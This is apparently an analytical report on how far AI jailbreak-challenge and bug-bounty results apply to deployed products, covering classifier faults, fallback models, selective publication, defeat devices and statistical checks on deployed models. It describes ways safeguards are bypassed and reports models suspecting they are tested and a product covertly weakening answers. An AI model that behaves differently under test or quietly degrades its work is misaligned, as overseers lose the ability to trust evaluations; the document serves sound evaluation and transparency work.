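A component test covers the third step. Engineers give the classifier a set of harmful and harmless texts and check the scores. If a product leaves out the files when it sends the text to the classifier, or loads another classifier's threshold, the component test can still give a perfect result, because the engineers supplied the complete text and the right threshold themselves. An end-to-end test sends a harmful request through the actual product and checks what comes back, so it can reveal a fault in any of the five steps.

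Having more products increases the risk of a serious fault. Suppose a company offers a model through six products, each with these five steps, and each step independently has a 1% chance of a serious fault. The chance of at least one fault is then 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. The 1% is invented, and real faults are often shared between products. An end-to-end test of one product would miss any fault that exists only in the other five.

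An installation error in Anthropic's first bounty let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. In later tests on recorded attacks, *Constitutional Classifiers++* counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the conversation at any point while the model was answering, and it notes that this may underestimate how often attacks succeed. Such a test would not have detected the installation error, since the classifier did flag the text. The bounty revealed the error because the participant was attacking the assembled system.

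Such a fault can also be worse than an ordinary jailbreak. If a product never sends its answers to the classifier, the attacker doesn't need a new trick for each question, and how long the classifier held out in a challenge is irrelevant. Applying a verdict on the classifiers to a product therefore also requires evidence that the product has no such fault. The risk extends beyond Anthropic, since the version of GPT-5.5's safeguards that OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute had a configuration issue.

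### When another model answers

Fallback, in which a less capable model answers a flagged request, creates a problem for outside testers. They may attack one model and record the answers of another. What happens after the classifiers flag a request to Fable 5 depends on the surface, as Anthropic explains in the system card:

- In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the latest Claude Opus model answers, and the app tells the user which model it was.
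- In the main API, the request is simply refused by default, with a category for the reason. Developers can choose to turn on fallback.
- In some other interfaces, fallback is always on, and the session log records it.

A careful tester can therefore tell the models apart, but a spreadsheet containing only prompts and answers has lost the information. The effect on the results can be large. Let f be the share of attacks that the classifiers flag, a the success rate of the attacks they miss, and b the success rate of the flagged attacks against the fallback model. The success rates a tester would measure are

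with blocking: (1 − f) × a

with fallback: (1 − f) × a + f × b

Suppose the classifiers flag 95% of attacks, 20% of the unflagged attacks succeed against Fable 5, and 30% of the flagged attacks succeed against Opus. The tester measures a success rate of 1% through the API and 29.5% in the app. Nearly all the successes in the app are answers from Opus, so a headline that attributed them to Fable 5 would be wrong.

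They would also be less dangerous on average. In Anthropic's test of exploiting flaws in Firefox, Mythos 5 without safeguards produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic published no cyber capability scores for Fable 5 because the classifiers flagged the tests so consistently that the scores would have been almost the same as Opus 4.8's. Researchers who test Fable 5 in the app and find it mediocre at hacking may have measured Opus 4.8 without realising it.

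The blocking figure still understates how easily the app can be misused, because the fallback model has weaker safeguards. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could rewind after a block and gave it short cyber tasks, most of which even older Opus models could do. It completed 5% of the tasks on Fable 5 and 57% on Opus 4.8 with that model's usual safeguards. A user whose flagged request goes to Opus 4.8 faces those weaker safeguards. But the same user could have chosen Opus 4.8 from the start, so fallback gives an attacker little they didn't already have.

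The public part of the bounty tested another deployment of Opus 4.8, with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Participants found no universal jailbreak for it, but a reader could easily mistakenly apply that result to the Opus 4.8 that customers use, which Anthropic's automated attacker got past more than half the time.

The fallback model also changes, because Anthropic uses the latest Opus model. Opus 4.8 could answer a flagged request in June and Opus 5 could answer the same request in August, even if Fable 5 had not changed.

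### Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development

In its first days, Fable 5 had a safeguard that gave testers no notice. When users asked for help developing leading AI models, such as building the systems that train them, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic limited how useful the answers were. The original system card described this as "not visible to the user". Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

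Anthropic says it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky models without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected some developers to ignore them. Researchers who usually disagree about AI safety objected to the secrecy. As Goldman describes it, they complained that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't.

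Anthropic apologised and reversed the decision within about a day of the launch on 9 June. WinBuzzer (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement of 11 June that flagged requests would "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8". The same day, Anthropic rewrote the relevant parts of the system card and noted the change at the front.

One security argument for hiding a safeguard is that an attacker who sees a refusal knows to try something else, while one who gets a poor answer may think the attack has worked. The automatic grader in Anthropic's February 2025 demo, by contrast, showed attackers whether they had succeeded. But a hidden safeguard also misleads honest testers. Someone who measured Fable 5's skill at AI research on launch day could have received weakened answers and concluded that the model was less capable than it is. The figure of 0.03% of all traffic understates the effect on that tester, whose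 questions would all have been about the restricted topic.

### Statements of scope

Developers often say which configuration their figures describe, though readers can easily miss it. OpenAI says near the start of the GPT-5.5 card that, unless noted otherwise, the results come from "an offline setting", meaning outside the live product. Anthropic calls its harmful-request results for Fable 5 a "point-in-time snapshot" from early June 2026.

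The clearest example is OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which covers a faster model that shares GPT-5.5's name. OpenAI tested the model alone for disallowed content, "without system-level safeguards". It also tested biology requests on the model alone, but when the results were worse than for earlier models, it repeated the synthetic tests with the automated monitors on.

| Share of safe outcomes on the hardest biology set | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.5 Instant |
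|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 89.4% | 81.3% | 48.1% |
| Model with monitors | 97.4% | 94.9% | 92.3% |

By itself, GPT-5.5 Instant failed on more than half of these deliberately difficult requests. The monitors caught about 85% of its failures, which brought it close to the other two models. Both rows are accurate, but someone who read only the first would greatly underestimate the safeguards in the monitored product. Applying the second row to a product without monitors would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of almost seven. The second row also leaves out account bans, and it comes from a fixed set of requests, not from people adapting to the monitors.

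Two people using ChatGPT can also get different safeguards from the same model. OpenAI adds restrictions on sexual and gory content for users it believes may be under 18. On those topics, a user's safeguards may be stricter or looser than the ones tested, depending partly on whether OpenAI has guessed the user's age correctly.

### One result, three users

In the public part of the Fable 5 bounty, about 100,000 attempts produced no universal cyber jailbreak. According to Anthropic, participants worked in a setup based on Claude Code, where they could write the system prompt and use extra tools. How much can we infer from this result about three people who attack the model the day after its launch?

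The first user is on Claude.ai, where the classifiers are probably much the same as in the bounty. The deployed system is stronger in that Anthropic can ban the account, but weaker in that the user can edit a conversation after a block, which participants couldn't do. The bounty result is reasonable evidence that a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 itself would be hard to find in the app. It provides no evidence about the answers Opus 4.8 gives after a flag, because those have Opus 4.8's usual safeguards.

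The second user writes software that attacks Fable 5 through the API. By Anthropic's estimate, participants in the bounty made about 100 attempts an hour. Software that started one attempt per second, with many running at once, would reach the bounty's total in about 28 hours. Most automated attempts would be less inventive than a person's, and Anthropic might well ban the account before it made a thousand attempts. The gap is therefore negative if bans are slow and may be positive if they are fast. The bounty didn't test bans. Anthropic's automated attacker, which completed 5% of its short tasks on Fable 5, is closer to this user's situation than the bounty was.

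The third user works for a Glasswing partner and uses Mythos 5. The cyber safeguards that withstood 100,000 attempts are switched off for this account, so a malicious employee, or a thief with the employee's password, can ask for an exploit without needing a jailbreak. The bounty result therefore provides no evidence about cyber misuse by this user. Preventing that misuse depends on how well Anthropic chose its partners, how well they protect their accounts, and how quickly someone would notice the misuse.

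## How a developer can hide or overstate the gap

The Fable 5 bounty supports different conclusions about different users, and every developer that publishes a challenge result has to decide how far the result applies. A developer hides the gap if it presents the result as a description of the product, when the deployed configuration may be weaker than the tested one. It overstates the gap if it dismisses a successful attack by claiming that production is different or already fixed, without showing that the attack would fail there.

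A developer can hide or overstate the gap without writing anything false. It can hide the gap by naming the product instead of the specific configuration that was tested. It can overstate the gap by saying "our production system has additional protections", which may be true even if those protections would not have stopped the attack in question.

### Choosing the label after the result

Whether the safeguards hold or break in a challenge, the developer can treat the product as the system that was tested or as a different one.

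| | Product treated as the same system | Product treated as a different system |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards held | The product gets the credit, which hides the gap if the product is weaker | The product gets little or no credit |
| Someone broke them | The break counts against the product | The break doesn't count, which overstates the gap if the attack also works on the product |

Any of the four descriptions can be correct. Anthropic, for instance, gave up credit it might have claimed when it said the prototype from its first private bounty was too impractical to deploy. The problem is when a developer chooses the description after seeing the result.

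Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong system holds in 90% of challenges and a weak one in 40%, and that a reader considers the two equally likely beforehand. Suppose also that the developer said in advance that the tested system is the product. If the system holds, the result favours "strong" by 0.9 / 0.4, or 2.25 to 1, and the reader's confidence that the product is strong should rise from 50% to 69%. If it breaks, the result favours "weak" by 0.6 / 0.1, or 6 to 1, and the reader's confidence should drop to 14%. The break is more informative in this example, and the developer has a motive to explain it away.

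Now suppose the developer decides after seeing the result, and calls the product the same as the tested system after a success and different after a break. A reader who accepts both labels goes up to 69% after a success and stays at 50% after a break, so their confidence can rise but never fall, even if the system is weak. The developer would announce "nothing here counts against our product" whatever the result, so the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1 and is not evidence either way. The challenge result still has some value as evidence if the developer publishes it, but the reader has to judge independently how similar the two systems are.

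A developer can have a legitimate reason to treat a successful defense and a break differently. If the deployed configuration has everything the tested one had, plus account bans, it should be at least as hard to break, so a successful defense carries over to the product, while a break may not. But the developer has to show that the deployed configuration is the better protected one, and the claim is much more convincing if the developer described the extra protection before anyone attacked. The developer also has to show that the extra protection stops the particular attack, since bans, for instance, do little against an attack that needs only one conversation.

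### Publishing the best of several results

A developer can also run several challenges and publish only the one that went well. Keep the same figures, and suppose the developer tries three equally strong configurations, announces a success if at least one of them holds, and stays quiet about the others. The probabilities of an announcement are

strong system: 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999

weak system: 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784

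and the ratio falls from 2.25 to 0.999 / 0.784, or about 1.27 to 1. The reader should therefore move from 50% to only 56%. With more attempts, the success soon means almost nothing.

| Configurations tried | Chance a strong system yields a success to publish | Chance a weak system does | Ratio in favour of "strong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 2.25 |
| 2 | 99% | 64% | 1.55 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 78.4% | 1.27 |
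| 5 | Over 99.9% | 92.2% | 1.08 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 99.4% | 1.01 |

The unpublished results can matter more than the published one. A developer could issue the same press release whether all three configurations held or only one did, but the full record favours "strong" by about 11 to 1 in the first case and "weak" by 16 to 1 in the second.

This practice also hurts honest developers. A reader who thinks the developer is equally likely to have run one challenge or three should give a published success a ratio of about 1.6 to 1, even if the developer ran only one. A developer that ran only one challenge therefore has a good reason to say so.

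The calculation assumes that the three configurations are equally strong and that only luck decides which one holds. If their strengths were unrelated and the developer launched the one that held, it would keep its full 2.25 to 1, because the other results would be no evidence of its strength. Configurations from one developer usually share a model and a training method, so the correct figure should fall between the calculated one and 2.25 to 1. The remedy in either case is to challenge the winning configuration again and publish the second result, whatever it is.

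The best measurements of this effect come from a ranking of chatbots, not of safeguards. On LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their question, and each model gets a score based on the votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let some companies test many private variants of a model without having to publish all the scores. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on LMArena, but they also tried the method themselves by entering two identical copies of one Cohere model under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models from other companies or laboratories between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so the difference was probably chance, and a company that published only the higher score would have gained 17 points without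 improving its model.

If those margins are ordinary 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Variants that really differ offer more to choose from. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, the scores were 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Part of that gain may be genuine, because the better-scoring version may actually be better. (For their simulation, they give a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another, so the real entries are the safer guide.)

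"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that LMArena make every score permanent and public, and limit private testing to a few variants, perhaps three at a time. In the safeguard example, a limit of three would not help much by itself, because three attempts already reduce the ratio to 1.27. Publishing every result would help far more.

### Llama 4, Volkswagen and deliberate swaps

Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta variants on LMArena shortly before the company released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, plus 16 on a separate ranking for images. They didn't have the variants' final scores, so they can't say how much Meta gained by choosing among them.

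Meta then entered a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" in LMArena's ranking, where it briefly placed second, but released a different model under the name Llama 4 Maverick. LMArena said that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder (2025) describes the customised model's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, changed its rules and added the released model to the ranking.

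Meta partly disclosed the difference. Its launch announcement, also quoted by Willison, credited the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that the entry's name was correct. But Meta put the score in the same sentence as the released model's price and performance, and did not explain that people who downloaded the model would get a different version. A careful reader could have noticed the word "experimental" but could not have known how large the difference was. These facts don't establish that Meta meant to deceive anyone.

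Volkswagen and its Audi and Porsche brands deliberately installed software that detected when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only then. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. According to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty*, the company pleaded guilty to three felony counts, including conspiracy and obstruction of justice, and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion penalty. In the plea agreement, it admitted the facts alleged against it.

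Regulators call such software a defeat device. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, applies the term to AI and requires three things:

- Something about the input differs between the test and ordinary use.
- The system behaves differently depending on that feature, and neither the system nor its operator declares this.
- As a result, the system does better on the test's stated criterion than it does in use.

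A filter that openly refuses a jailbreak attempt is not a defeat device, because a defeat device is undeclared. Ferrara counts Llama 4 as a defeat device, but Meta used the word "experimental", so it is debatable whether the swap was undeclared.

A developer could easily build a defeat device for a jailbreak challenge. Organisers often give participants separate accounts or a special way into the model, for good reasons such as free use and record-keeping, so the developer already knows which requests belong to the challenge. It would only have to apply a lower blocking threshold to those requests without disclosing it.

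There appears to be no publicly documented case of a developer deliberately giving safeguard testers a stronger configuration than its customers got. Ferrara collects 30 cases of AI systems that behave differently under test and classes 11 as engineered. The main examples are hidden triggers planted in models, training on benchmark questions, and Llama 4. The lack of a known case is mildly reassuring, but it would be more so if outsiders regularly compared tested and deployed safeguards. Without such comparisons, a gap can go unnoticed, as when Volkswagen's cars passed their official emissions tests for years before anyone measured them on the road.

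A model can also behave differently under test without anyone planning it, and Ferrara puts the other 19 cases in this group. In the system card, OpenAI reports results from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In 22.1% of samples, a late version of GPT-5.5 wrote that it suspected it was being tested, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4. Apollo's tests did not concern jailbreaks, so this doesn't establish that GPT-5.5 refuses more when it suspects a test. If it does refuse more, a challenge could overstate the product's robustness even when the developer deploys exactly the configuration it tested.

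### What OpenAI's account of GPT-5.5 supports

Intent is much less of an issue in the UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI published the unfavourable result itself, and each sentence of its account may well be accurate. But the account mixes results for different configurations, and readers can easily combine them into a conclusion that none of them supports.

| What OpenAI reports | What it supports | What it leaves open |
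|---|---|---|
| The institute found a universal jailbreak that worked on all the malicious cyber queries OpenAI provided, including in multi-turn agent sessions | Experts could break the configuration they attacked | How that configuration differed from the one OpenAI launched |
| The attack took six hours of expert red-teaming to develop | A break within a working day is possible | How long such a search takes on average |
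| OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards | The launch safeguards were not the ones the institute broke | Whether the updates stop this jailbreak |
| A configuration issue "in the version provided" kept the institute from verifying the final configuration | The institute has no verdict on the final configuration, good or bad | What the issue was |
| The launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from the external red-teaming campaigns | Those known attacks no longer work | Whether the institute's jailbreak works, and how hard it is to find a new one |

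The six-hour figure is a single observation. If experts find jailbreaks at a constant rate, one search that took six hours is compatible with a true average between about 1.6 and 237 hours (a 95% interval). The lower end would mean that the safeguards barely slowed an expert down, and the upper end that the institute was lucky. OpenAI also doesn't say how many people were involved, so one expert may have worked for six hours or several may have shared the work.

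The last row is open to the most serious misreading. The card does not say that the institute's jailbreak fails on the launch configuration. OpenAI's statement that the final configuration blocked all verified jailbreaks is about "these campaigns", meaning the external red-teaming campaigns, which the card describes under a separate heading from the institute's test. Someone who also reads that the institute found a jailbreak and that OpenAI updated the safeguards will probably conclude that the institute's jailbreak is fixed.

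OpenAI presumably had the details of the attack. If so, it could have rerun the attack on the launch configuration without the institute's help and reported the result in one sentence. It may have done the test and not mentioned it. Outsiders can't tell, and the omission doesn't prove that the attack still works.

Even for the external campaigns, the clean result is weaker evidence than it sounds. A developer that keeps updating its safeguards until they block every jailbreak on its list before launch can report a clean result whether the system is strong or weak. The result is therefore little evidence about attacks nobody has found yet, with a likelihood ratio close to 1 to 1. It also covers only "verified" and "high-severity" jailbreaks, and OpenAI doesn't say how many reports it failed to verify or rated as less severe.

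The institute's break is the best evidence about how hard such safeguards are to defeat, but it concerns an earlier version than the one OpenAI launched. The updates probably made the launch version somewhat stronger, by an unknown amount. The institute later tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks in each. So with enough time it probably could have broken the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards too, though perhaps not in six hours.

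Some press reports changed where the configuration issue occurred. OpenAI's phrase "the version provided" most naturally means the copy it gave the institute. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* places the issue "in the deployed version", and DigitalToday places it "in the deployment environment". Readers of either could conclude that paying customers were using faulty safeguards, which OpenAI did not say or imply. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* avoids this by reporting only that a configuration issue had prevented the institute from verifying the final version.

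The Decoder also used the heading "A universal jailbreak bypassed every safeguard". The institute got prohibited answers to every query on OpenAI's list, but OpenAI's description of the attack doesn't mention account bans, so it is unclear whether the attack would have survived them. These mistakes make the product look worse than the evidence does. A journalist has no commercial reason to flatter OpenAI but may be drawn to a dramatic story, and leaving out which version was tested is enough to produce one.

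### "Already fixed" and "not the product"

OpenAI may have overstated the gap in a dispute over GPT-5, though it is hard to be sure. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, sent 120 prompts to GPT-5 and to the older GPT-4o. It classed 63 of GPT-5's answers as harmful, compared with 52 of GPT-4o's. Although the study wasn't a jailbreak challenge, OpenAI responded with both of the usual defences, according to Futurism. It said that the study did not reflect improvements it had made to ChatGPT in early October, and that CCDH had used the programming interface instead of the chat product, which supposedly has more guardrails.

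A dated record supports the first defence. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) confirms that the company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, and reports that the update reduced responses falling short of the company's desired behaviour by 65% to 80% in conversations about mental and emotional distress. So OpenAI did not invent the fix to answer its critics. But the percentages come from OpenAI's own evaluation, which used its own definition of a bad response. If the same reduction applied to CCDH's prompts, between 13 and 22 of the 63 harmful answers would remain. Nobody knows whether it does, but sending the 120 prompts to the updated product would test it.

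The second defence is valid but limited. If the chat product has extra layers, a test through the programming interface may overstate how often ChatGPT users receive harmful answers. But other companies build their apps on that interface, so the study is still evidence of what their customers could receive if those companies add no protections of their own.

Both defences would be easier to accept from a developer that also applied them to good results. If a developer says a bad result from the interface doesn't count against the chat product, it shouldn't use a good one to promote that product. OpenAI is fairly careful about this in the GPT-5.5 card. It stated alongside the results that the disallowed-content estimates cover only the model, before any critic had complained.

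A developer's claim that a problem is already fixed is particularly hard to assess when the product keeps its name through every change. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4o became unusually agreeable in April 2025. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had evaluated it days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. It remains unclear exactly which version produced the worst answers and which one replaced it. A developer can truthfully say that a finding is out of date in such a case, even though nobody outside the company can confirm it.

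### Reasons for withholding detail

Developers have two respectable reasons for saying little about the configuration behind a result. Details help attackers, and configurations change so often that any description would soon be out of date.

The first reason is strong for some details. The text of a working jailbreak, the exact blocking threshold and the wording of a classifier's rules would all save an attacker time. The same goes for the news that a particular jailbreak still works, and a developer can reasonably wait until it has a fix before publishing that. But a reader who wants to judge a challenge result needs much less:

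| Detail | Use to an attacker | Use to a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the jailbreak | High | Low |
| Exact thresholds and classifier rules | High | Moderate |
| Which layers were switched on | Low to moderate | High |
| Whether the tested configuration is the one that launched | Very low | High |
| Dates, hours and number of participants | Very low | High |
| Number of configurations tested, with all results | Low | High |

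An arbitrary label such as "configuration 14" lets a reader see whether two results concern the same system without helping an attacker. OpenAI evidently did not consider it dangerous to reveal that experts had needed six hours, or that the institute had not verified the final configuration. If the institute's jailbreak no longer worked at launch, it is hard to see how saying so could have been dangerous. If it still worked, there was a case for delaying that disclosure, but readers of a card full of favourable results would have wanted to know that something was missing.

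A developer can also give an outside evaluator details that it keeps from the public, as OpenAI did when it let the institute read the safety reasoner's chain of thought during the tests of GPT-5.6. Bounty participants are in a weaker position because non-disclosure terms may prevent them from correcting a misleading summary.

The second reason, constant change, doesn't explain leaving out the date, only why a developer can't promise that today's product matches last month's test. A statement such as "On 23 April, the launch configuration blocked these attacks" stays true however often the safeguards change afterwards. OpenAI already acknowledges in the GPT-5.5 card that named models keep changing. It takes its comparison figures for older models from their latest versions, and warns that these figures may differ slightly from those it published at launch.

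A developer that calls an old break obsolete because its system keeps changing can't consistently rely on an old success, unless it can show that its changes have only made the safeguards stronger. If the system changes too fast for anyone to describe it, withstanding a jailbreak challenge in April is weak evidence about the product in June.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, suggests that the useful details fit into a few sentences. Under the standard, developers should say which tested versions were identical to the deployed model, or state clearly that none was. For any that differed, they should say which had the full set of deployment safeguards and which had a reduced set. If they didn't test the final version, they should estimate how the capabilities of at least one tested version differ from it, and a description in words is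 enough. Developers can report all of this without publishing a threshold or an attack.

STREAM was written for tests of what a model can do, so a report on a challenge to the model's safeguards needs to include more, especially the number of attempts and what happened to each known jailbreak. It would be even better to decide on these additions before the test and publish the decision.

### What an accurate claim would look like

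After a challenge in which the safeguards held, a developer could write something like this (all the details are invented):

> Between 2 and 27 March, 60 experienced red-teamers spent 1,900 hours attacking configuration 14 of our biology safeguards in the chat app. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Participants broke configurations 9 and 12 in our two other challenges this year. Configuration 14 served all users of the chat app from 2 to 18 April. On 18 April we raised the biology classifier's threshold to reduce false positives, and nobody outside the company has attacked the new configuration. The challenge did not cover our API, which uses different settings.

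This is less impressive than "no universal jailbreak in 1,900 hours", and the two earlier breaks might attract bad press. But readers could tell from it which users the result applied to, for how long, and how much luck might have been involved.

For the institute's test of GPT-5.5, most of the necessary facts are already public. The brackets mark what OpenAI would have to add:

> The UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak for an earlier configuration of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert red-teaming. We then updated the safeguards. On the launch configuration, that jailbreak [failed / still worked / was not retested]. The institute could not verify the final configuration because the version we gave it had a configuration issue, which [did / did not] affect customers. In separate campaigns, other red-teamers found [number] high-severity jailbreaks that we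 verified, and the launch configuration blocks all of them. Outside experts have spent [number] hours looking for new jailbreaks in the launch configuration and found [number].

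## Checking from outside whether the deployed system is the one tested

A statement such as "Configuration 14 served all users of the chat app from 2 to 18 April" is more credible if someone outside the company can check it. Outsiders can read the version labels and change logs that developers publish, or compare the system's answers over time. With the developer's cooperation, they can also get cryptographic evidence of what is running.

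### Version identifiers and change logs

Developers label their models fairly precisely. Each Claude model has an ID, which customers' software includes in its requests. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not change the "weights or configuration" of an existing ID, and releases any updated model under a new one. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training.) But Anthropic uses "configuration" more narrowly than this report does, and warns that the infrastructure around the model, including the request router and the safety classifiers, can change under the same ID. A customer who always calls Fable 5 by its ID therefore has Anthropic's word that the model has not been retrained, and so that retraining has not weakened the safeguards (premise 2). The ID gives no such assurance about the surrounding safeguards (premise 3).

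OpenAI offers dated versions such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, but some of its model names only point to another model. For instance, gpt-5.6 points to gpt-5.6-sol, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Testers who record only the pointer may not know later which model answered them. OpenAI also retires models, and outsiders can't repeat a test on a model after it is shut down. OpenAI announced 10 August 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-5.2-chat-latest.

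Some interfaces return a code called system_fingerprint with each answer. OpenAI (2023) defined it as representing the "backend configuration that the model runs with", and Microsoft tells developers to use it to monitor backend changes. A new code shows that something has changed but doesn't identify the change. The code exists to help developers reproduce an answer, and OpenAI's definition doesn't commit the company to changing the code when it adjusts a separate classifier. An unchanged fingerprint is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards are unchanged.

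Change logs can also omit changes to safeguards. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards on 7 August 2026. The *Claude Platform release notes* for that day list four new features for managed agents but don't mention the biology classifier, and neither do any later August entries. Anthropic announced the change in a separate post, but customers who relied on the release notes would have missed it. Outsiders can't tell how many smaller threshold changes got no post.

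System prompts are only partly public. For each current model, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt used in its apps, and this version applies to some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that other chats, including those with web search on, use unpublished versions.

Cisco's release system, described in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025), would make outside checks much easier. The company never alters a guardrail after releasing it. It installs each new version beside the old one, and several can run at once. Before customers get a new detection model, Cisco runs it on stored prompts, and staff examine where its results differ from the old version's. The new version then scores production traffic in shadow mode, and customers move over gradually, with the option of going back.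 The process takes days to weeks. Simple text-matching rules for known attacks go out faster, and each release has its own identifier.

While both versions are running, an evaluator could send them the same attacks and compare the results. A challenge result could also include the exact guardrail version. A date alone doesn't identify the configuration, because two customers may have different guardrails on the same day during a migration. Outsiders would benefit only if Cisco told customers which version had screened each request.

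### Comparing answers statistically

Outsiders who don't want to rely on labels can examine the answers themselves. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two different answers to one prompt don't prove that the model has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare many answers at once:

1. The tester collects about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from a trusted reference, such as published weights on the tester's own computer, and the same number from the service.
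2. For any two answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token.
3. The tester averages this count over pairs from the reference (a), pairs from the service (b) and mixed pairs (c). The distance between the two sources is a + b − 2c.
4. The tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance. If at most 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

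If both sources are the same model, a, b and c are about equal, so the distance is close to zero. In an invented example, reference pairs agree at 12 positions, service pairs at 14 and mixed pairs at 10, so the distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6.

In simulations, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked models. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the test prompts were unrelated to the training data. That makes it useful for premise 2. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. All of Together AI's services passed. The researchers disclose that Liang co-founded that company and say it did not see the results before publication.

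Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has the weights of GPT-5.5 or Fable 5, but outsiders can compare the service with itself at an earlier date. At almost no cost, the organisers of a challenge could save a few hundred ordinary answers while it is running, and anyone could later test whether the model behind the product still answers in the same way.

A provider can defeat the test by changing only some answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a compressed model with answers from the original. When 20% of the answers came from the compressed model, the test detected the mixture about as rarely as it raises a false alarm. A provider could also recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the original model. Even honest providers can be hard to verify, because different software and hardware can produce different text from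 the same model. Cai and colleagues compared commercial services with their own copies of two models on 100 prompts, with randomness turned off, and never got an exact match.

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish honest variation in a provider's answers from substitution of another model. They run the model the provider claims to use and measure how improbable each answer is under that model. A different randomness setting or an added system prompt tends to shift all the answers together, so they first adjust for a common shift and then count the answers that are still unusually improbable. In audits of 200 requests where the provider had swapped 10% of the answers, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time for 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions. Two older tests, one adapted from Gao and colleagues, detected none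 in the main comparison once the researchers had calibrated them to tolerate the same honest variation. But API-TAIL detected one substitute closely related to the claimed model in at most 7% of audits with long answers. It also needs the claimed model's weights, which rules out the closed models in the challenges discussed so far.

An agent's choice of tools may identify its underlying model better than its prose does. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often a service picks each tool in set situations, and reports distinguishing all 630 pairs of models tested.

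All these methods were designed to detect a different model, and a safeguard change is harder to detect because it affects far fewer answers. The last classifier design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused 0.05% of production traffic. Suppose an update doubled that to 0.1%. In a sample of 250 ordinary answers, the chance that the update affected none of them would be 0.9995^250, or about 88%. A tester who used random Wikipedia passages as prompts, as Gao and colleagues did, would probably see even fewer affected answers. The 10% substitution that the older tests failed to detect affects 200 times as many answers as this update.

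A tester can do better by choosing prompts that the safeguards are likely to act on. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited unofficial resellers of well-known models, using prompts that included two standard sets of harmful requests. Some resellers' answers differed from the official model's. The paper warns, however, that passing doesn't prove a reseller is faithfully serving the official model, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

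### How many prompts a comparison needs

For safeguards, a more direct method is to send harmful requests to both versions and compare the shares that get blocked. If p₁ and p₂ are the true block rates, the number of prompts needed for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which means a false alarm in one comparison out of 20 when nothing has changed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. To tell a 99% block rate from a 97% one, the tester needs 7.85 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 765 prompts per version.

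| Block rate before | Block rate after | Prompts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | About 100 |
| 99% | 97% | About 765 |
| 99% | 98% | About 2,300 |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | About 23,500 |

If the share of attacks a safeguard blocks drops from 99% to 97%, the share that gets through triples. A tester with only 100 prompts per version would notice this less than one time in five, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be very little evidence that the versions perform the same.

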